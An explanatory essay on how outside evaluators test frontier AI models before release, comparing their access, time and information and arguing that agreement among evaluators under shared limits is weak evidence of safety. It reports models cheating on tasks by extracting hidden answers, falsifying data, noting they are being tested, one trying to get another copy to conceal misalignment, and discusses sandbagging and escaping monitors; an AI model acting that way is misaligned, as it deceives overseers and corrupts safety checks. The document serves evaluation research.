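# Shared access limits among external AI evaluators and what their agreement is worth

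## How outside evaluators test an AI model before release

An external evaluator is an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's model or reviews the developer's safety claims. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, run their own tests before a release and often invite outside organisations to run more. Some tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and others check for undesirable behaviour, such as misleading the user. Developers use the results to help decide which protections a model needs and whether to release it. They also cite the results to governments and the public as evidence of safety.

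The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, put it at a few dozen organisations worldwide. Five of them recur in what follows:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests autonomy: how long a piece of software or research work a model can finish without help.
- Apollo Research tests for strategic deception and sabotage, for instance whether a model hides something its developer would want to know.
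- SecureBio, a nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology.
- Irregular, a security laboratory, tests offensive cyber skills.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose name until February 2025 was the AI Safety Institute, covers chemical and biological misuse, cyber attack, autonomy and the strength of a model's protections.

### One test, step by step

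OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and a post by METR (2026) describe two of the outside tests.

The work starts with a contract. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post about the evaluation before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential material, and it reports changing no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Under its standing terms, SecureBio keeps control of its methods and write-up, refuses any funding that depends on the results, and forbids developers to train their models on its tasks.

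The developer then chooses what to give the evaluator. A model's weights are a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it, so OpenAI keeps them on its own servers. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint an evaluator tests may differ from the version the public later uses. SecureBio worked with several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one it understood to be representative of the launch candidate.

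The evaluator reaches the checkpoint through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and receive its replies. Evaluators usually get access through an API key, a kind of password. Paying customers have keys too, but the model's safeguards apply to them. If someone asks a public chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, at least two safeguards should apply. The model has learned to decline, and a separate filter reads the exchange and blocks it if the model answers anyway. OpenAI switched off its biology filters for SecureBio. It also gave both evaluators a helpful-only version, which they call "railfree". This version has not learned to refuse and would try to answer the question about the virus.

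METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text can reveal things the answer does not. For example, a model that has found the hidden solution to a coding task may write there that it will copy the solution, while the finished program shows no sign of copying.

METR then ran a suite of software tasks to measure the model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. SecureBio ran four sets of difficult biology questions and three exercises that required the model to plan and use tools, such as rebuilding a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. Its scientists also questioned the model directly. For GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, three SecureBio biologists spent about 22 hours in conversation with two checkpoints,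 which they could access from 2 to 9 April 2026.

Evaluators prepare as much as they can in advance because the time is short. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI's account from its first year of testing, describes how the institute writes its methods, scoring rules and draft report before it receives the model. AISI also sorts its tests by depth. Automated tests take a few days, and manual probing takes one to two weeks. The deepest tests can take several weeks, with domain experts probing the model at length and volunteers sometimes attempting tasks with and without its help.

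A model's raw score depends heavily on how the evaluator runs it, and trying to draw out its best performance is called elicitation. Evaluators can change the wording of prompts or add scaffolding, which is software around the model that gives it tools, manages its files or lets it try again. For example, a model that fails a programming task in a single reply may pass once it can run its code and read the error messages. The most intrusive method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, such as several hundred worked answers in virology. AISI says evaluators need fine-tuning access. Developers usually know best how to get good work out of their own models, and OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex harness (OpenAI's scaffolding for coding work) and also gave SecureBio suggestions.

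Finally, the evaluator reports to the developer. SecureBio sends its report before publication so that the developer can mark confidential business information, but the developer may not remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker. Part of the result appears in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's capabilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, has short summaries of tests by SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and AISI. The summary of Apollo's three days of testing fills two paragraphs. When an evaluator publishes nothing itself, the public sees only the developer's excerpt. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, told NPR that transparency is "quite poor overall right now".

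### Three aspects of access

Two evaluators with access to a model can still differ quite a lot in what they are able to learn about it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer says about the model, and how much time the evaluator has.

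They divide the first aspect, model access, by depth:

- With black-box access the evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, but cannot look inside.
- Grey-box access opens some of the interior. The evaluator may see the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on data of the evaluator's choosing.
- White-box access gives the evaluator full use of the activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text) and the gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). The evaluator can also set the objective for fine-tuning, not only the data.

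Charnock and colleagues count helpful-only versions of a model, its raw chain of thought and the option to switch off filters as black-box access, since none of them exposes the model's internals. By this definition, METR had black-box access to GPT-5.6 Sol, although this went well beyond what a customer gets.

Model information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. It helps evaluators interpret results. For example, an evaluator who has seen the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) can tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it did not know the answer or because it was instructed not to give it. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they do not have time to design new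 tests, build scaffolding for the specific model or repeat runs that went wrong.

Having a lot of one aspect of access does not make up for lacking another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) is very hard to find by sending the model inputs, even for an evaluator who has the full training dataset. Deeper access also takes longer to use. Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three levels, each including everything in the level before it.

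| Level | Model access | Model information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt and tools; topics in the training data; statements about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 adds | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Detailed methods of internal tests; further settings of the deployed system | At least 20 business days |
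| AL3 adds | White-box: activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct testing of the filters | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues judge that even AL1 supports no more than basic assurance. They think developers could provide AL2 now. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, they found that no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed-weight model, one whose weights stay with the developer. They based their levels on public information, so private arrangements may go further.

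Developers have reasons to limit access. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a model fine-tuned not to refuse requests would help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues believe that secure interfaces and contracts can contain most of this risk. Even an evaluator with every form of model access in the first row of the table falls short of AL1 if it has less than 20 business days, or four working weeks, for testing. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

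### Finding a capability and failing to find one

In one SecureBio exercise, a model must design genetic sequences that evade the screening software used by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the exercise, although the method it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with access only to the launch candidate would have recorded a failure that reflected the model's refusal training rather than its grasp of biology.

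A success shows that a model can do a task, at least under the test conditions, but a failure does not show that it can't. The model may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread the instructions, run out of its computing budget, lacked a tool or deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). Evaluators therefore treat a measured score as the minimum a model can do. OpenAI describes the evaluations of GPT-6 Astra as "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and adds that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could elicit more capability than its own tests or its outside partners' tests did. AISI wrote of its early work that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the most that a determined user might get from a model.

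How evaluators count refusals can determine whether a model reaches a level of concern. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, and treated an expert score of 80% as the level of concern. Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 90% when it counted them as right. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound. That bound allows for refusals, but not for questions the model got wrong and might have got right with better elicitation.

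Evaluators also need to check a model's successes. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's software tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it discarded them. METR considers none of these estimates robust. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

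A model's failure on a test is better evidence that it lacks an ability if the evaluator can rule out some of the other explanations. When METR tested GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Both methods depend on what the developer is willing to share.

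The same holds for tests of behaviour. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, GPT-6 Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, which shows that it sometimes does so. Apollo did not take the low rate as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned, because the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested and the testing period was short.

A reassuring report is thus largely a record of what evaluators looked for and did not find. If one evaluator finds nothing because of clumsy prompts or a weak scaffold, a second may do better, and if the second also finds nothing, there is more reason to believe that there is nothing to find. But a limit that the developer sets for everyone can make all the evaluators miss the same thing. If a capability would emerge only under fine-tuning and no evaluator may fine-tune, the fifth evaluator will miss it for the same reason as the first.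 How much does agreement among evaluators add to a single evaluator's report when they all work under the same limits?

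## What access evaluators have had, model by model

Readers have to piece together how far evaluators share the same limits from system cards and evaluators' reports, which often omit even the length of testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by miclchen, compiles the durations that are public. It is second-hand evidence. Miclchen produced it with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked it, and asks readers who need verified information to go to the original sources. At least one attribution looks wrong, because a sentence credited to "Stein et al." appears word for word in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues.

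### Tests before GPT-5

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations with developers going back to March 2023, when METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Later testing periods were short, according to miclchen's figures. In 2024 METR had 12 days with OpenAI's o1-mini and six with o1-preview, finishing three days before the launch. In February 2025 it had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one released, and it did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. For OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, in April 2025, the system card lists 15 days and METR reports three weeks, which agree if OpenAI counted working days.

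Some of the longer reported access periods are for a whole testing programme rather than an individual tester. OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before its launch, but did not state how long any one tester had access. Google gave outside groups "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

### Releases since GPT-5

The evidence is fuller from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) outlines its test of that model, and METR later published a dated account of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, compared the practices of eight developers. These sources also mention another evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is AISI's US counterpart.

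A dash in the table means that the source named in the row gives no details about that form of access. The evaluator may still have had it.

| Release | Evaluator | Time | Version and safeguards | Reasoning and background information | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Nine organisations, including METR | Over two weeks and up to three, for the longest | Early checkpoints and launch candidates; at most, a helpful-only or base version without filters | METR had the model's reasoning reviewed and received answers to a checklist | Future of Life Institute; METR |
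| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI, Apollo | Under a week each | Pre-release snapshots | – | Charnock and colleagues; Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks | An early checkpoint, then the final one | Visible reasoning; written assurances | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | – | – | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
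| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | – | – | miclchen |
| | CAISI | One week | – | – | miclchen |
| | Apollo | – | Two checkpoints, received on 24 and 26 January | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | – | Final checkpoint and a helpful-only version | Raw chain of thought; questionnaire answers; internal incidents | METR |
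| | SecureBio | – | Included a helpful-only checkpoint | – | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo | 3 days | Near-final version | Chain of thought for two days | OpenAI |
| | AISI | "Limited", no figure | – | Raw chain of thought | OpenAI |
| | SecureBio | – | Pre-release and helpful-only checkpoints with filters off; two versions with safeguards | – | OpenAI |
| | Irregular | – | – | – | OpenAI |
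| | Four private red-teaming organisations | – | Safeguards on, with feedback on what they blocked | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | – | – | – | METR |

METR's list of evaluation reports does not include GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, is not in that list or in miclchen's compilation.

### Limits that nearly every evaluator faces

The most widely shared limit is the lack of access to a model's internals. No row in the table records an evaluator fine-tuning the model, reading its activations or computing gradients. The missing records don't prove that no evaluator had such access, because developers seldom list what they withheld. But the Future of Life Institute asked what the deepest access was, and for every developer with an answer it was some version of the model behind an API. Charnock and colleagues also found in January 2026 that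 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed-weight model. The limit does not apply to developers who publish their weights. METR tested models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement.

The testing of Astra's safeguards comes closest to an exception. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations what it calls "controlled grey-box access". The API they used reported which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, so testers could work out whether the model itself had refused or a filter behind it had stopped the attack. This helps testers look for ways around the safeguards, but it doesn't show what the model could do after further training.

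OpenAI's own staff and systems have more access than outside evaluators. Its internal red-teamers could read Astra's chain of thought and the company's internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made weaknesses easier to find. Some of its filters read the model's activations while it writes and pause the answer if they suggest harmful content is coming. The summaries of the outside tests mention no evaluator who could use Astra's internals for safety work.

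Helpful-only versions partly substitute for fine-tuning access, since an evaluator might otherwise fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. But OpenAI trains these versions, and evaluators use them as provided. If that training left an ability suppressed or damaged it, every evaluator given the same version would see the same low score.

Nearly all evaluators also depend on the developer's choice of checkpoint, and these checkpoints vary in how close they are to the released model. AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo had a near-final version of Astra, and METR had the final GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it released the same version of Grok-4 that went through the last round of safety tests.

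METR's diary of the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test shows what this dependence can involve:

- On 4 November 2025 METR received an early checkpoint, and the next day a way to see that checkpoint's reasoning.
- On 7 November it received a second checkpoint. Four days later OpenAI told METR to treat this one as final.
- On 12 November OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
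- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR used results from after the warning unless it was clearly discussing the early checkpoint. It could do this because OpenAI had noticed the bug and told METR. An unnoticed bug in a shared checkpoint would distort the results of everyone who tested it, and their agreement would make the distorted result look more reliable.

### Limits that are common but uneven

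Almost all evaluators are short of time, but some have much less than others. The known periods in the table run from three days to about three weeks. Evaluators of the same model can also get different amounts of time. According to miclchen's figures, AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while CAISI had a week. There is no clear trend towards longer testing. Apollo had three days with Astra in 2026, half as long as METR had with o1-preview in 2024.

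The longest access periods appear in the Future of Life Institute's comparison. Google reported giving an evaluator three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI reported more than five weeks with Grok-4. Only xAI's figure certainly exceeds the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Neither company named its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check how they used the time.

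An evaluator's period of access can be longer than the time it spends testing. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time with Opus 4.6 than the dates of the two checkpoints suggest. Apollo had three days with Astra, but it had high-throughput access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. AISI measured skills that might help Astra escape monitoring, such as solving hard problems without writing out its reasoning, but ran out of time to complete the tests in which Astra would act as an agent. This left AISI less certain about whether those skills would defeat a monitor in practice.

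Query caps can shorten a test further. Google and xAI gave evaluators higher quotas than ordinary customers get but still capped their requests per minute or tokens per day. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported no caps. Caps matter most for long tasks. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task, partly because OpenAI's interface did not let METR's scaffold request several replies at once. The suite had 170 tasks, so a low daily cap could have prevented METR from finishing in two weeks. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, so the allowance probably did not hold the score down.

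Confidentiality is also common, although it mainly limits what the public learns. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI let evaluators of GPT-5 publish results from tests on the released model without approval, but required its consent for findings from before the release. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into the system card. At Google, in-house experts rated the severity of the outside groups' findings and wrote the reports. Anthropic and xAI allowed independent publication after a review and possible redactions. Z.ai required no approval once the model was released.

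These terms affect how much several published reports are worth together, because readers can't tell whether another evaluator found something it was not free to publish. They do not lower the score an evaluator can obtain.

### Limits that vary between evaluators

Outside evaluators do not always have to test a model with its safeguards on. The Future of Life Institute's comparison gives the deepest access that each developer reported granting:

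| Developer and model | Deepest access given to any evaluator | Longest period | Query caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | API; state of the safeguards not given | Not given | Not given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Over two weeks, up to three | Not given |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | Over three weeks, up to five | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Over five weeks | Yes |
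| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base version, no filters | Not given | None |

A base version is a model before the training that turns it into an assistant. The comparison found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Google's filters-off access is more limited than the helpful-only access at the other three developers, because the model keeps its refusal training. So evaluators of Gemini 2.5 Pro could still have mistaken a refusal for a lack of ability.

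The comparison has two weaknesses. For xAI and Z.ai it relies on the companies' answers to a survey, and for every developer it records the best terms that any evaluator received. OpenAI's entry also lists the standard API with its ordinary filters, so some of the nine organisations that tested GPT-5 may have had little more access than a customer.

Safeguards varied among the versions of Astra that evaluators tested. SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint, with filters off, to measure the model's knowledge of biology, and two safeguarded versions to measure how well it refuses. Gray Swan, a company that tests resistance to attacks, ran 1,810 attacks on a version with safeguards enabled, which was appropriate because it was testing whether instructions hidden in a web page or a file could hijack the model. It matters more whether evaluators can have safeguards removed when they want to measure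 capability, and OpenAI has allowed this for biology. In its summary of Irregular's cyber tests, OpenAI does not say which version Irregular used.

Access to the model's reasoning also varies. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, but Apollo could not, so Apollo had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison when it measured how often Astra remarked that it was being tested. AISI read Astra's raw reasoning and also checked the summaries that the user API provides instead. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

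Even an evaluator who can see the reasoning may have little opportunity to use it. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and hopes to cover all its main tests. Its access to the reasoning did not include zero data retention, a developer's commitment not to store the evaluator's prompts and the model's replies. Evaluators want this to protect their private test material. Anthropic applied it to the external tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI offered it on request for GPT-5 where technically feasible.

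### What OpenAI told METR

The widest differences may be in what developers tell evaluators. For GPT-5, METR relied on OpenAI's statements about four things: the capabilities it expected the model to have, the pressures the model had been under in training, how to elicit its best performance, and the tools and permissions it would have. METR considered the evaluation "a big step forward" in judging whether a model risks a catastrophic loss of control. It used the same approach for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and this time METR published a summary of what OpenAI had asserted:

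- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and no direct training pressure had taught the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured matched the trend OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.
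- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also gave METR confidential information about how fast its models might improve. To judge the risk from models OpenAI would develop over the following six months, METR extrapolated the past trend from the model it had tested. A developer may use a model internally before releasing one as capable, so it may be further along the trend than its releases suggest. Before receiving the confidential information, METR had assumed that OpenAI's internal models were 60 days ahead of its public ones. The information made METR more confident in its final upper bound.

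Statements like these can partly substitute for access that an evaluator lacks. METR could not inspect the training process for signs that it had taught the model to conceal its reasoning, so it asked OpenAI about this instead. METR sent its questions on 5 November, received answers to the most critical ones on 10 November, and sent OpenAI the preliminary report on 14 November. It did not verify the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

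For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers on key claims from an earlier METR questionnaire and shared incidents from its internal use of the model, including some in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour. It added that if later models seem to misbehave less, they may only have become better at avoiding detection, and that telling whether this is so would take deep access to the developer's internal systems, not just an ordinary test before release.

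METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February 2026. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review of the same report, answers to more than two dozen questions and other non-public evidence. METR was checking the company's argument here, and a reviewer can learn things from internal documents that no amount of API testing would show.

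OpenAI's summaries of the Astra tests by Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular mention no comparable exchange. If METR knows more about a model's training than those three evaluators do, its report can add something that theirs lack. Giving every evaluator the same written assurances would remove this difference but would not make their findings independent, because they would all start from the same mistake if OpenAI were wrong about what its training had taught a model.

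## The case that shared limits make agreement weak evidence

Critics of black-box testing argue that it cannot establish that a model is safe. If they are right, a second evaluator with the same access cannot establish it either, and two matching reports are weaker evidence than two independent opinions.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives a full version of this argument. It states that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. A language model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they may still have asked the wrong questions even after any number of harmless answers.

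Access to a model's internals can provide some evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor checking whether a model changes its answers to suit the user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model doesn't seem to do this. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the information it would need to pander. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect, and that deeper access is necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient.

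They make a similar argument about fine-tuning. Developers train models not to use harmful abilities, but the abilities can lie dormant, and researchers have brought them back with further training on a small number of examples. An auditor who cannot fine-tune the model cannot search for dormant abilities this way.

Later critics mostly agree. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that deeper access will matter more as auditors reach the limits of black-box analysis. Apollo Research (2024), three of whose staff co-wrote the 2024 paper, wrote in a post of the same title that rigorous safety evaluations should include looking inside the model. These critics are not fully independent of each other either. Casper and Tlaie both co-wrote the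 paper by Charnock and colleagues that sets out the three access levels.

Most of this work is about what a single audit can establish. When several audits share a limit, what they establish together depends on how that limit affects their scores.

Let θ be the capability that matters, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests defining as the score a model would probably reach with as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. The paper concedes that there is always some way to improve a model's performance, so θ depends partly on a judgement about how hard attackers will try. The evaluator reports a score, M, which may be lower than θ.

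### A score with a cap

Some limits stop every score at a fixed value, c. The evaluator's score is then

M = min(θ, c)

A model whose true capability θ is below the cap c scores θ. Every model at or above the cap scores c, which shows only that θ is at least c. Statisticians call this a censored measurement. A bathroom scale with a maximum of 150 kilograms gives one for anyone heavier.

A statistician judges how well a hypothesis about the capability θ fits the scores by how probable it makes them. For a score below the cap c, this is the probability of that exact value, while for a score at the cap it is only P(θ ≥ c), the probability that the capability is at least c. If the first score is at the cap, a second evaluator with the same test and cap adds no evidence, because when θ is at least c, the second score is certain to be c as well.

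A score at the cap should make the reader more worried about danger. Suppose that before testing there is a 50% chance that θ is at least c, and a 20% chance that it is above a danger level higher than c. A score at the cap raises the chance that θ is above the danger level to 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. If ten more evaluators also report c, the chance stays at 40%. But a reader who mistakes c for the model's true capability will conclude that the model is below the danger level and that eleven evaluators have confirmed it.

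Evaluators can detect some caps. If a model completes every task in the test, or uses up its computing budget while still making progress, the evaluator knows to report "at least c".

A hidden cap is more dangerous. For example, training may have taught a model to give weak answers on certain subjects without openly refusing. An evaluator who records a score of 40 can't tell whether the model's capability is 40 or whether it is higher and something is limiting the score. Agreement from other evaluators doesn't settle the question, because they would record 40 in either case. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box auditors cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests could also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

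Charnock and colleagues note that a model's chain of thought can help reveal a hidden cap. A developer's assurance, like the one OpenAI gave METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, can help rule one out. Evaluators who have neither have less reason to treat a low score as the model's true limit, even if many of them agree.

### A gap that every evaluator shares

Other limits lower every score, including those far below any cap. The score of evaluator i is then

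Mᵢ = θ − g − eᵢ, with g ≥ 0 and eᵢ ≥ 0

Here g is the gap that shared access limits create for every evaluator, and eᵢ is evaluator i's own shortfall, for example from clumsy prompts or a weak scaffold. If fine-tuning would raise a model's score by 15 points and no evaluator is allowed to fine-tune, those 15 points are part of g.

Suppose a model's true capability is 80 and the danger level is 75. Shared access limits lower every evaluator's score by 15 points, and three evaluators fall short by a further 12, 5 and 2 points, so they score 53, 60 and 63. The highest score is the most informative because it has the smallest individual shortfall. With many evaluators, some of them very skilled, the highest score approaches 65, which is the true capability minus the shared gap (θ − g). Every evaluator therefore places this dangerous model at least 10 points below the danger level.

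The evaluators cannot discover g by comparing their scores. The difference between any two of them is

M₁ − M₂ = e₂ − e₁

and g has dropped out. Close agreement therefore shows that the evaluators had similar individual shortfalls, which may mean that they were all competent. It has no bearing on how far they all are from θ.

Some limits add to both g and eᵢ. If every evaluator has only a week, none of them can build a scaffold designed for the model, and the points lost as a result are part of g. One evaluator may still choose better prompts than another within that week, which affects only eᵢ. The loss of any ability during the training of a helpful-only version is also part of g.

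*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that decision-makers keep conservative safety margins, which works if the margin is larger than the gap. With a margin of 10 points, a decision-maker would treat the best score of 63 as a possible 73 and still wrongly consider the model safe. A margin of 17 points or more would be enough, since the best score is 17 points below θ. Agreement among the evaluators doesn't help decision-makers choose a margin. To choose one, they need someone to test a model with deeper access and compare the results, as researchers have done with models whose weights are public.

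METR has reason to think its scores err in the other direction, because it has found that AI agents rarely do as well in real-world work as on benchmarks. It therefore treats its benchmark estimates as rough upper bounds on real-world capability. The overestimate from a test that is easier than the real task could cancel out some or all of g. This is a fair objection to the assumption that every score is too low, but it does little to make agreement more informative. METR bases the adjustment on earlier models, and if a new model breaks the pattern, METR and any other evaluator relying on it will be wrong together.

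### What three reassuring reports are worth

Decision-makers often need a probability that a model is dangerous more than they need a score. The following example uses illustrative numbers, which nobody has measured for a real model.

There is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, there is a 60% chance that the evaluators' shared access can reveal the danger. If it can, each evaluator has an 80% chance of finding the danger, independently of the others. Otherwise, none of them does. No evaluator raises false alarms.

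Out of 1,000 such models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. The shared access can reveal the danger in 120 of the dangerous models but not in the other 80. One evaluator catches 96 of the 120. It gives reassuring reports on the 24 it misses, the 80 it cannot detect and the 800 safe models. Of these 904 reports, 104 are about dangerous models, so a model with one reassuring report still has an 11.5% chance of being dangerous.

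Three evaluators together miss only about one of the 120 detectable dangerous models, but they also miss all 80 hidden ones. About 881 models receive three reassuring reports, and about 81 of those, or 9.2%, are dangerous. An unlimited number of evaluators would catch the last detectable one, which would still leave 80 dangerous models out of 880, or 9.1%.

Each evaluator misses 52% of dangerous models, so a reader who treats the three reports as independent would expect all three evaluators to miss about 14% of them (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.52), or 28 of the 200. That reader would put the chance of danger at 3.4%, little more than a third of the correct figure. Casper and colleagues warn that poor audits can increase trust on false grounds. Counting dependent reports as independent can do the same, even when every evaluator is honest and competent.

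The second report adds so little because, if a model is dangerous and one evaluator has missed the danger, there is a 77% chance (80 in 104) that the shared access cannot reveal it. In that case, no other evaluator with the same access can correct the mistake.

The result changes a lot if the access reveals the danger in 95% of dangerous models:

| Reassuring reports | Access suffices for 60% of dangerous models | The same reports, wrongly treated as independent | Access suffices for 95% of dangerous models |
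|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
| Two | 9.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% |
| Three | 9.2% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Unlimited | 9.1% | 0% | 1.2% |

In general, let p be the prior chance of danger, a the chance that the access suffices and d the chance that an evaluator with sufficient access finds the danger. A dangerous model then gets past n evaluators with probability

s = (1 − a) + a(1 − d)ⁿ

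and after n reassuring reports the chance of danger is

ps / (ps + 1 − p)

More evaluators shrink the term a(1 − d)ⁿ towards zero. Only better access can shrink 1 − a.

Much of the dispute about external evaluation is therefore about the value of a. One report with 95% access leaves less risk than unlimited reports with 60% access. Even raising access from 60% to 75% would bring the risk after a single report down to 9.1%, which is as low as unlimited reports could bring it at 60%. Two people who agree on how good the evaluators are can still disagree about what three reports are worth, because someone who believes that current access reveals nearly every danger can reasonably take comfort from them, while someone who thinks it misses 40% of dangers should take little more comfort from three than from one.

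The value of *a* can also differ between questions about the same model. For an evaluator testing what a model understands about viruses, access to a helpful-only version with the filters off may put *a* close to the 95% column. For a hidden behaviour that only a rare trigger sets off, the same access may put *a* much lower than 60%. So one set of matching reports can be strong evidence about biology and weak evidence about sabotage.

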